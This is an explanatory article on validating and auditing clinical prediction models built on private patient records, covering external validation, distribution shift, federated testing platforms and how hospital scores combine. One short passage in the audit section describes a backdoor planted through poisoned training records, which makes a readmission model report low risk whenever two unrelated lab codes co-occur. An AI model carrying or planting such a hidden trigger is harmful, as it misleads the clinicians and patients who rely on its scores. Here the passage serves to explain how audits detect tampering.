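# Validating and auditing models trained on private data without public test sets

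## Why can some models not be checked on a public test set?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. In medicine, these examples are mostly patient records. A common medical model is the clinical prediction model, which uses what a hospital knows about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, such as death within 30 days or a return to hospital after discharge. To test the model, evaluators run it on records that were not used in training, called test data, and compare each prediction with what happened to the patient. The correct answer attached to a record is called its label.

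In much of machine learning, the test data are public, so anyone can rerun a developer's test and check the published score. Researchers can also compare different models on the same records. For example, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) tested a range of foundation models (large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) on a common set of medical tasks. Public test data also give investigators who suspect a fault other than inaccuracy a sample of ordinary, trustworthy records to experiment with.

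Medicine has too little public test data. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes weaknesses in two of the main health record collections open to researchers. EHRSHOT covers many prediction tasks but few patients, and MIMIC-IV consists mainly of acute and critical care. Published methods also start from different records, so comparing them fairly required retraining every method on the same patients.

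Many medical models have no public test set because the patient records it would contain are private. For example, *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that draws on the records of 2,100,646 patients. These records contain about 220 million dated events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions. The team trained the main network to predict the next event in a patient's history, then froze it and fitted a small classifier on top for each of 74 clinical questions, such as whether a child will need a transfusion before going home. Researchers may ask the corresponding author for relevant data, but the records "cannot be made publicly available due to patient privacy restrictions", so nobody outside the hospital can rerun the 74 tests without its help.

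### Why patient records stay closed

Privacy law is the reason researchers give most often, usually together with ethics approval. *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* used records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. American rules on protected health information applied to the records, and the ethics board had approved their use for that study only. Only researchers affiliated with the hospital group may apply to see them.

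Contracts can also prevent researchers from releasing test data. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* used discharge summaries from St Vincent's Hospital in Australia. The researchers published their code but withheld the text, citing contractual obligations to the hospital.

Consent is another obstacle to publishing patient records, because most of this research was done without asking patients for it. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier SickKids study, reports that the institutions waived consent because the work looked back at existing records. A review board waives consent for a particular use, and putting the records on the open web would be a different use.

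Removing names is not enough to make patient records safe to publish. A long list of dated events is nearly unique to one patient, and a rare diagnosis, an age and a week of admission may together identify a single child. A hospital cannot take the records back once it has published them, and it cannot know what other information a reader will combine with them.

### Records open to approved researchers

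Some data holders (the hospitals or other bodies that control private records) share records after removing or altering details that could identify patients. The best-known example is the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, or MIMIC. Its current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers about 365,000 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. The curators replaced every patient identifier with a random number. They shifted each patient's dates by a single random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, which hides the real dates but preserves the time between events such as two blood tests. Anyone over 89 is listed as 91.

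Even so, access to the records is restricted. According to the MIMIC website, a researcher must complete a course on human-subjects research and then sign an agreement. Users promise PhysioNet, which distributes the data, that they will not try to identify anyone or share their access, and that they will use the records only for lawful scientific research. Approval may take several business days, and PhysioNet warned applicants of significant delays after staffing changes in a June notice in its *2026 News* (2026). Other hospitals have adopted this approach with variations. Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, released Brazilian hospital records under "Contributor Review", in which data contributors vet requests for access.

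MIMIC, which medical papers often call "publicly available", is available only for research. A university group with time to wait for access can use it, but a company checking a product, or a patient checking the model that scored them, may well not qualify.

Making records public can also make them less useful for testing, because people who download them can train on them. A model trained on the test patients' records will look better than it is. This is presumably why the curators of MIMIC, the field's standard shared dataset, withdrew 15,748 patients in November 2022 to keep as an internal test set.

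### What an auditor may lack

An auditor is a person or body outside the development team who checks a model. An auditor may lack any of four things. Patient records are the obvious one, but the other three can be missing even when the auditor has the records.

A test set also needs labels. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) state in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that a test dataset must, at a minimum, contain the information the model needs and each patient's outcome. Outcomes take time to observe. One of the SickKids tasks is to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital that switched the model on today would have new records but almost no outcomes to score the predictions against for the first month.

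An auditor may also lack the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Riley and colleagues note that some developers provide a model only as a software object or through a server, so the auditor can submit records and receive predictions but cannot inspect the model itself. Privacy can also be a reason to withhold weights. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends that hospitals share weights instead of raw records, but acknowledges that weights still raise some privacy concerns. The MIMIC curators are stricter and ask users to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only under the original agreement. The SickKids team promises to publish its training code, but its statements on data and code do not mention the weights.

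Finally, outsiders may not know how the developer trained the model, including which records were used, who handled them and which version resulted. Often they don't even know the version. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) surveyed 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. Among those that named a model, 67.8% gave a version, an access date or equivalent detail. Among randomised trials, the design that doctors trust most, the share was half. A reader who doesn't know which system a trial used cannot repeat the trial, even with all the patient records.

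Each gap calls for its own remedy.

| What the auditor lacks | What this prevents | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Running the model on the patients it is meant for | Send the model to the data holder and get scores back (federated evaluation), work from summary statistics, or test on substitute data |
| Labels | Scoring the predictions | Estimate performance from predictions on unlabelled records |
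| Weights | Looking inside the model | Query the model through a server and study its answers |
| Knowledge of the training | Ruling out leaks and tampering from the model's history | Search the finished model for traces of single patients and for hidden rules |

The same model can also have more than one of these gaps. An outsider trying to check the SickKids model would have an unusually full description of how it was trained, including the optimiser settings, but neither the records nor the labels.

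### What validation measures

Validating a model means measuring how well it predicts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Riley and colleagues explain it as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

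Suppose a model gives five patients these chances of readmission: Ana 0.80, Ben 0.50, Cal 0.35, Dee 0.20 and Eve 0.10. Only Ana and Cal are readmitted. Pairing each of them with each of the other three patients gives six pairs. Ana has a higher score than all three, and Cal has a higher score than Dee and Eve but not Ben. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Whether that is good depends on the problem. Riley and colleagues remark that 0.8 might count as high in one field and 0.6 in another, where prediction is harder.

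The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. The five predictions above add up to 1.95 expected readmissions, close to the actual 2. If every prediction were halved, the order would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the predictions would add up to only about one readmission. A hospital that used them to plan its beds would set aside far too few.

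A model can also be accurate on average but wrong for high-risk patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was 0.81, and total deaths were within about 1% of the number expected, but it overestimated the risk for patients with a predicted risk above 20%. The SickKids team scored its models by AUROC, with a mean of 0.884 over the 74 tasks, but AUROC doesn't measure whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome.

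The source of the test records matters just as much. In internal validation, they come from the same source as the training data. The SickKids figure comes from internal validation. The team sensibly tested on admissions later than any in the training period, but these were to the same hospital, and some of the patients had been there before. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn against calling two halves of one dataset "independent" just because no patient appears in both.

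External validation tests a model on records from a source that was not used in training. Riley and colleagues add that the evaluator must apply the model exactly as the developer specified it, without refitting. Scores often fall in external validation. In *DeLLiriuM*, a study of delirium in intensive care, one neural network's AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.717.

The SickKids team tested its model on MIMIC and reported a mean AUROC of 0.823 over 36 tasks. But it kept only the main network fixed and trained new final classifiers on MIMIC patients, so this is not an external validation by the stricter definition. The result is evidence that the network's summaries of patients are useful in another hospital, but it does not show how well the finished Toronto predictors would perform there.

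Most such losses come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Sometimes the patients differ. The median age at admission, for example, was 7 in the SickKids test cohort and 54 in MIMIC. Sometimes the only difference is how the records name events. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard event names in their own patients' histories with the hospital's local names. Of the hundreds of thousands of local descriptions, only two matched the standard ones. The mean AUROC dropped from 0.884 to 0.848, even though the children and their outcomes were the same.

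The team used MIMIC here in place of records from other hospitals, which it did not have. Surrogate data are any data that an evaluator uses in place of private data, whether real records from somewhere else or synthetic records from a simulator or generative model. Their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble data from the patients in question. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited people between 40 and 69, so a model's performance in younger or older people remains uncertain. For much the same reason, records from an adult hospital in Boston are a poor substitute for records from a children's hospital in Toronto.

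All this makes "validated" a weaker claim than it sounds. Collins and colleagues complain that readers take the word to mean a model has been approved, when it may mean only that someone ran a study. A model's performance varies by place and over time, and no model can be proven permanently valid.

### What an audit adds

Validation checks whether a model works, and for whom. Riley and colleagues recommend separate scores for groups such as the two sexes or different ethnic groups. An audit also checks two things that a high score does not show: whether the model leaks its private training data and whether anyone has tampered with it.

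A model can leak training data through memorisation, which means retaining facts about particular records beyond the general patterns that the developer wanted. Accuracy tests do not measure memorisation, so a model might predict readmission very well and still hold enough detail about one child's history for a determined user to extract it.

Tampering can be done through a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. For example, someone with access to a readmission model's training data could add records that train it to report a low risk whenever two unrelated laboratory codes occur on the same day. The model could still predict as well as one without the backdoor for patients who lack that pair of codes, so its AUROC may not reveal the tampering.

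Closed records also make it harder to search for memorisation and backdoors. To test for memorisation, it helps to know which patients were in the training data and which were not. Many methods for finding backdoors need records that the auditor can trust to be free of triggers. A public test set would have provided those records, but for the SickKids model their natural source is the hospital whose model is being audited.

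## How far do results on the developer's own data carry over to other hospitals?

A developer can test a model on hospital records held back from training to learn whether the patterns it found hold for other patients. A model can fit its training patients almost perfectly by learning chance patterns in their records, and the test exposes this because those patterns do not recur in the held-back records. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, call this kind of generalization reproducibility and distinguish it from transferability to other populations or settings.

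The score can overstate the model's performance even at the home hospital. One cause is leakage, where the model gets information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. For instance, the same patient may appear in both the training and test records, or an input may indirectly reveal the answer. A model that estimates systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual readings) should not receive the mean arterial pressure, because that figure depends on the systolic one.

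Repeated tuning against the same test set also inflates the score. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and publishes the one that scores best. If chance moves each measured score by about 0.02 and the errors are independent, the published version will score about 0.84 on average. Versions scored on the same patients have correlated errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Picking the best of several models is common. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of intensive-care models and found that 37 had done so. A whole field can overuse a test set in the same way, and 23 of the 47 studies used MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database.

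A model may also rely on features peculiar to one site. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that a model may learn to recognise a particular scanner, or the ruler that a clinic places beside a suspected melanoma before photographing it. Held-back photographs from the same clinic contain the same rulers, so a model that relies on them still scores well. Careful splitting can prevent leakage, and a fresh test set can undo the effect of tuning, but only records from other sites can reveal this reliance.

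### A blood pressure model that failed elsewhere

Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, took unusual care to prevent leakage, but their model still failed outside the database it was trained on. They trained the model, which combined several sets of decision trees, on 7,167 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to estimate a patient's average blood pressure from other information, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. They tested it internally with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five groups, keeping all of a patient's records in one group, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups. For the external test, they used 1,060 patients with complete data from eICU, a research database covering many hospitals.

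To prevent leakage, the developers deleted every input whose name contained a blood pressure term and every ratio built from blood pressure, then checked that no remaining input had a correlation above 0.65 with the answer. These filters don't catch everything, because the inputs they describe include whether the patient died, which nobody knows during the stay. The inputs and the answer are also averages over the same stay, so the model reconstructs blood pressure rather than forecasting it.

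Their main measure was R², which compares the model's squared errors with those made by giving every test patient the group's average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the test group's average. Suppose three patients have pressures of 110, 120 and 130. Predicting the average, 120, for all three gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which total 200. A model that predicts 115, 120 and 125 has a total of 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. A model that predicts 125, 135 and 145 puts the patients in the right order, but each prediction is 15 too high. Its total is 675, so its R² is 1 − 675/200, or about −2.4. A negative R² therefore means that the model did worse than predicting the test group's own average, which the model isn't given. The predictions can still contain information,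 such as the order of the patients in this example.

| Inputs | R² on MIMIC-III | R² on eICU | Typical error on MIMIC-III (mmHg) | Typical error on eICU (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.248 | −0.024 | 14.84 | 18.69 |
| 16 shared by both databases | 0.214 | −0.115 | 15.27 | 17.32 |
| Without medications | 0.210 | −0.076 | 15.22 | 19.16 |
| Without laboratory results | 0.180 | −0.049 | 15.50 | 18.92 |

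The results in the table are for systolic pressure, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error. On the developer's own data, the full model explained only about a quarter of the variation between patients. On eICU, it did no better than predicting the average pressure for every patient.

Six of the 22 inputs were missing from eICU, and Azam and Singh suspected that filling them with the typical MIMIC value had caused the poor result. They retrained the model on the 16 inputs that both databases record, and R² fell further, from −0.024 to −0.115. They treat this as their strongest evidence that the relationships between the inputs and pressure differ between hospitals. But the typical error also fell, from 18.69 to 17.32 mmHg, and on the same patients a smaller error must give a higher R². The published figures imply that pressure had a standard deviation of about 18.5 mmHg among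 the patients in the first run and 16.4 in the second. The two runs were therefore probably scored on different eICU patients, so their R² values can't be fairly compared. Both values are negative, though, so neither version predicted pressure better than the average would have.

Attempts at repair achieved little. Stretching and shifting the predictions raised R² to 0.024 at best, but the researchers say they fitted this correction on MIMIC patients, so the result is weak evidence of what a correction fitted on local patients could do. Retraining with extra weight on the MIMIC patients who most resembled those in eICU gave an R² of −0.141. The researchers also mention earlier attempts on eICU that scored −0.30. An external test set, like an internal one, becomes a less independent check if a team keeps reusing it.

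### How large the loss usually is

Most published models lose less than this. In the kidney injury studies that directly compared results on the developer's own data with results on outside patients, Shi and colleagues found that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on the outside patients. One model fell from 0.853 to 0.755, while another fell only from 0.902 to 0.889. A few scores rose, in one case from 0.733 to 0.781, which can happen when the outside patients are easier to tell apart. Only 14 of the 47 studies had external validation, and teams with a disappointing result may be less likely to publish it, so the typical loss could well be larger.

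Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, because they trained the same methods on data from each of three health systems and tested them on all three. They used records of 122,251 intensive-care admissions from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC-IV, which experts had first translated into a common format. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, including death and the need for a ventilator. LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, had a mean AUROC of 0.793 in the health system where it was trained and 0.715 in the others. Because all the records shared a format, the loss of 0.079 (from unrounded scores) must come mostly from differences in patients, care and record-keeping.

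A generative event model, which first learns to predict the next entry in a patient's record, lost only 0.025, falling from 0.810 to 0.785. This small drop is encouraging, but the comparison may favour the generative model. The researchers describe fitting the final classifiers on "the training subset of each dataset", so the generative model seems to have been fitted using labelled records from the new hospital, whereas LightGBM was not. The SickKids team's test on MIMIC has the same limitation.

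### Can open records stand in for private ones?

Outside researchers can obtain only one of the three datasets in the same experiment, MIMIC. The results show what an auditor would have concluded about models from the two private systems using MIMIC alone.

| Model and training site | AUROC at home | AUROC at the other private system | AUROC on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Chicago | 0.787 | 0.730 | 0.685 |
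| LightGBM, Northwestern | 0.793 | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Generative, Chicago | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Generative, Northwestern | 0.809 | 0.776 | 0.790 |

Testing on MIMIC would have correctly shown that LightGBM loses a good deal of performance when it moves to another hospital, but the MIMIC scores were less reliable as estimates of performance at a particular hospital. They would have underestimated the Chicago LightGBM model's performance at Northwestern by 0.045 and slightly overestimated the Northwestern generative model's performance at Chicago, though by no more than the margin of error. If Chicago meant to use its model only in Chicago, the MIMIC score would have underestimated its performance there by 0.10.

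Real records from other hospitals are therefore a useful stress test. A large drop in performance on them is a reason to ask what the model depends on, and a small drop is mildly reassuring. But these records cannot replace the missing score for the private hospital. The conditions here were also favourable, because all three datasets covered adults in intensive care in large American hospitals and shared a format.

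### Is it the model or the patients?

A drop in the score can mean the model is faulty or the new patients are unlike those it was built for. To tell these apart, an evaluator first has to decide which patients the result should describe. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Alpers and Westphal ask researchers to write down two estimands: the performance they care about, such as accuracy in countries that supplied no training data, and the performance their data can measure. The differences between the two make up the validation gap. For example, a developer with records from one country must list "other countries" as untested.

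One analysis used data from a 1990s stroke trial to train models to predict death within 14 days, then tested them on a country left out of the training. Across the five countries with the most patients, AUROC fell by an average of only 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.028. However, results varied considerably between countries. For a model trained on 5,000 patients, the expected AUROC was 0.782 in countries included in the training and 0.772 in a new one, but the range of plausible values was about twice as wide for the new country (0.665 to 0.881). A small average loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss at any one hospital. The trial also applied the same entry rules and measurements everywhere, a consistency that ordinary hospital records lack.

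Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to separate the two explanations patient by patient. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it, on the developer's patients. It rebuilds the records of similar patients more accurately, so the rebuilding error measures how much a new patient differs from the developer's population. Evaluators can then score the model separately on similar and dissimilar patients. They can also reweight the outside patients so that, as a group, they resemble the developer's.

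The researchers tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a model of death within 30 days on four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. At four of the five, the model performed worse than in its internal test. After reweighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four, which suggests that the patients were different and the model was sound. At the fourth, Hospital 5, more of the gap remained, so the researchers suspect the model itself. Surgeons there also went in through the groin less often, in 56% of cases compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

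Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower is better, but the score also depends on how common death is. Death rates at the five hospitals ranged from 2.7% to 3.9%. Predicting the average risk for every patient would score about 0.026 at the lowest rate and 0.037 at the highest. Some of the gap between hospitals therefore comes from their different death rates, and reweighting may remove part of it, but we would learn nothing about the model from that.

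If a model does worse at other hospitals because their patients differ, that is acceptable only if the model will be used solely at the developer's hospital. A hospital that adopts the model also has to treat patients unlike those in the developer's data, and at all five hospitals the predictions for such patients were markedly worse. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that software could flag these patients and withhold the prediction where they are few, and that the developer should adapt the model where they are many, as at three of the five hospitals.

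The method is practical for private data because the developer can train the autoencoder once and send it to evaluators in place of the patient records, although it is itself a model trained on private records. It can only reflect differences that appear in the records. If two hospitals differ in something nobody recorded, their patients will look alike, and evaluators will wrongly blame the model for any resulting drop in performance.

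### What the FDA asks for, and what cleared devices have

The FDA's draft guidance addresses most of these problems. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the development team and generally collect it from sites that weren't used to develop the model. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate". It also recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups, and that they explain any difference between the tested and released versions so that reviewers can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test results.

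None of this is binding. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025. It had not finalised the text by October 2026, when it made doing so a top priority for the coming fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will be a set of recommendations. Under separate guidance on planned updates to AI devices, test data should likewise generally come from multiple sites that did not supply training data, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding.

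Outsiders can rarely check whether a device on the market meets this standard. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Public summaries gave the location of the study sites for 18.4% of them and the sample size for 46.7%. Without the locations, a reader cannot tell an external validation from an internal one.

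Evidence that devices help patients is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Of the 1,357 devices, they linked 34 to a registered trial and 12 to posted results. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Nearly all the trials excluded children. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, so clearance often doesn't require a trial.

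The count probably misses some trials, because the researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries to find them. Manufacturers may also have tested devices that have no trial, since many test accuracy on old records, and the FDA sees documents that the public does not. But even a model that kept its AUROC at every hospital would not help patients if doctors ignored it or had no useful treatment to offer.

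### Testing once or testing repeatedly

An external validation measures how a model performed at another hospital in the past. One proposal is therefore to replace it with recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and again at regular intervals. The evidence above gives this a good deal of support. Scores vary so much between sites that passing a test in Boston is weak evidence that a model will work in Chicago, and a local test uses patients from the hospital where the model will be used. Alpers and Westphal note that the validation gap may widen as practice changes, and want validation studies connected to continuous monitoring. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to monitor devices based on generative AI once they are in use.

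Local tests are not enough on their own. Many hospitals have too few patients to test a model reliably. Hospital 5 in the Dutch study was among the five largest contributors to the national registry, yet its 1,672 patients included only about 45 deaths in 11 years. With about four deaths a year, a model could get much worse before anyone could distinguish the decline from chance. A local test also comes after the hospital has chosen a product and connected it to its records, whereas external results help it decide whether to do so.

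Using the model also complicates later tests. If doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk and save some of them, its predictions for those patients will look wrong, and a useful model may appear to be failing.

There is a strong case for testing models locally in addition to testing them externally, but the case for replacing external tests with local ones is much weaker. External tests at several hospitals can screen out models that depend on one site's practices, and local tests can then detect whether a model fits a particular hospital poorly or gets worse over time. Keeping the external tests matters even more for outside auditors, who can see a hospital's local results only if the hospital chooses to release them.

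## How can a model be tested without moving the data, and who can trust the score?

In federated evaluation, a developer sends a finished model to hospitals that cannot release their records. Staff at each hospital run it on their own patients' records and send back only the results. This reveals far less about the patients than federated training, in which hospitals send back changes to the model.

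A single hospital could arrange this kind of test directly with a developer. Comparing results from thirty hospitals is harder, because they must all define the outcome the same way, put their records into the same format and use the same scoring code. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a free platform that the non-profit consortium MLCommons designed to coordinate such tests.

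### How MedPerf runs a test

A benchmark committee, which may include regulators, doctors and patient groups, defines the task by specifying which patients to include, how to label their records and how to score the predictions. It also supplies the software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run so that it behaves the same way on different computers. Separate containers prepare the data, run the model and calculate the scores.

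Suppose the committee wants to compare models that predict readmission within 30 days. The test would go as follows:

1. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own discharge records. The program converts them to the common format, checks for corrupted or anomalous entries and calculates summary statistics. Hospital staff supply the labels, in this case by finding out which patients came back.
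2. If the hospital agrees, the summary statistics go to MedPerf's central server, and the committee decides whether to accept the dataset.
3. Each developer puts a model in a container. The model has to complete a trial run before the committee admits it.
4. The hospital downloads the admitted models and runs them on its prepared records. The scoring container compares the predictions with the labels and writes the results to a file.
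5. Hospital staff read the file and decide whether to upload it.
6. The committee shares the combined results under rules that it set in advance.

The central server keeps a register of who is taking part, where to download each container and what the results were, but it stores no patient records or models. Developers and hospitals also register a hash of each model and dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a hospital can check that it has downloaded the same model as everyone else.

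Running a stranger's code beside patient records is risky because the code could copy them. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that new code has no network access and can read only some of the hospital's files. A person at the hospital must also approve every run and every upload. The platform's standard terms are meant to save time, because hospitals often need several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement.

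These safeguards protect the patients in the test set, but Karargyris and colleagues leave the privacy of the patients in the training set to the model's owner. If a model has memorised some of its training records, sending it to thirty hospitals gives thirty more organisations a chance to extract them. A developer can avoid this by keeping the model on its own server and letting hospitals send queries, but then the test records have to travel to that server, which federated evaluation was supposed to prevent.

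The hospital can also use its right to approve uploads to withhold a score it dislikes. Anyone reading the results of a federated test should therefore ask how many hospitals ran it but did not report their scores.

### A test at 32 institutions

The largest published trial of this approach is a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) used MedPerf to test 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. Eight of the institutions had supplied test cases to an earlier competition. The other 24 kept their scans on their own computers and had contributed no training data. Teams entered five of the models for this competition, and the organisers reused the other 36 from the earlier one.

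The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the region the model marks with the region an expert marked:

Dice = 2 × (size of the overlap) / (size of the model's region + size of the expert's region)

If the expert marks 100 small cubes of tissue and the model marks 80, including 72 of the expert's, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. Two experts outlining the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

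The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. At several others, the models did noticeably worse, especially on the core of the tumour. Scores varied much more between institutions than between the best models, so a hospital choosing among the leaders would have learned more from a local test than from the ranking. The top model failed on some patients' scans even at institutions that had supplied training data. In one case it marked a bright signal as swelling when a different disease had caused it. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current models may need adapting to each institution before hospitals can use them widely.

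The high scores may also be slightly inflated. To save time, experts at the federated sites corrected outlines drawn by older models, which had learned from the same collection of scans as the competitors. If an expert missed a mistake, a competing model that made the same mistake would have gained credit for it.

Practical problems took up much of the organisers' time. Setting up the software took several weeks, and the organisers had to fix faults remotely using log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted the models to another format. Some converted models then failed on the local graphics processors. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organisers left four out of the ranking. Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took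 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model and patient.

The labels were a more serious concern. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share the experts' outlines for 1,201 patients. An organiser inspected them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. In 43 cases, an annotator had marked blood as tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, perhaps because the training data contained some of the same errors. But more than half of the test cases had labels that nobody outside the hospitals checked.

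Because of privacy, the organisers also had little information about the patients or scanners behind each score, so they could identify the institutions where models performed poorly but often could not find out why.

### Testing in one hospital's locked cloud

A health system can compare products on its own patients, without a network of hospitals, by putting the records in a private area of a commercial cloud and having vendors send their models there. *ClinValAI* (Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for medical images, built at the University of Washington. The images stay behind the health system's firewall, and vendors upload their models in containers without seeing the data. A vendor can add a licence file to control the use of its model. Because the hospital rents the computers, it doesn't have to buy different equipment for each product.

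Much of the software deals with faulty files. Before a model runs, the system compares the images with a list of expected exams and removes corrupted images. It also fills in missing details, such as whether an image shows the left or right breast, from other parts of the file. After the model runs, the system checks that every exam has a score. Without this check, a model that crashed on images from an old scanner could appear more accurate than it was, because the failures would be missing from the results.

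Ramwala and colleagues tried the system on Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. They ran Mirai on 26,449 exams of 14,291 women and took the outcomes from the state cancer registry, which was more reliable than waiting for women to return to the same hospital. In 543 cases, a cancer diagnosis followed within five years. The five-year AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 in seven earlier groups of patients in the United States and elsewhere.

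Because the team had each patient's result, it could check calibration and performance across groups as well as the overall score. Mirai slightly overestimated risk in the first two years but was reasonably well calibrated after that. The team found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, race or breast density. However, only 31 of the 543 exams that preceded a cancer diagnosis came from Black women, so the test could easily have missed a real difference by race.

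The trial provides little evidence about whether vendors will accept these terms, because Mirai's developers had already made the model public. Ramwala and colleagues planned to test three commercial models next.

### Combining scores from several hospitals

If a coordinator averages the hospitals' AUROCs to report a single figure, the result is not the AUROC of the pooled patients. AUROC is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and pooling adds pairs of patients from different hospitals. The separate AUROCs contain no information about these pairs.

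In this example, each of three hospitals has one patient who was readmitted and one who was not:

| Hospital | Predicted risk, readmitted patient | Predicted risk, other patient | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The model ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, so the average AUROC is 1.0. Pooling the six patients gives nine pairs of one readmitted patient and one who stayed out of hospital. The readmitted patient from A has a higher score than all three who stayed out, the one from B has a higher score than two of them, and the one from C has a higher score than only one. The model ranks six of the nine pairs correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.67. It is lower than the average because a score of 0.5 means something different in each hospital.

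Pooling can also make a useless model look informative. Suppose three hospitals have 100 patients each and readmit 30, 20 and 10 of them. A model gives every patient the average risk at their hospital. Patients in the same hospital all get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 at each hospital. The pooled AUROC is 0.64, but only because the hospitals with higher scores also have more readmissions.

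The right figure therefore depends on the decision. A doctor choosing which patients on a ward need a follow-up visit should look at the AUROC within hospitals. A health authority sharing a team of nurses among all three hospitals needs to rank patients across them, so the pooled AUROC is more relevant. To calculate it, the coordinator could ask each hospital how many patients with and without the outcome fall into each narrow score band. Very small counts might identify someone, so hospitals may want to merge some bands. The Brier score is easier to combine because it is an average over patients, so weighting each hospital's score by its number of patients gives exactly the pooled score.

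An average score can be correct and still not show that the model does badly at one hospital. Mirai's five-year AUROC averaged 0.76 over the eight groups of patients but was only 0.70 in Washington, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.72.

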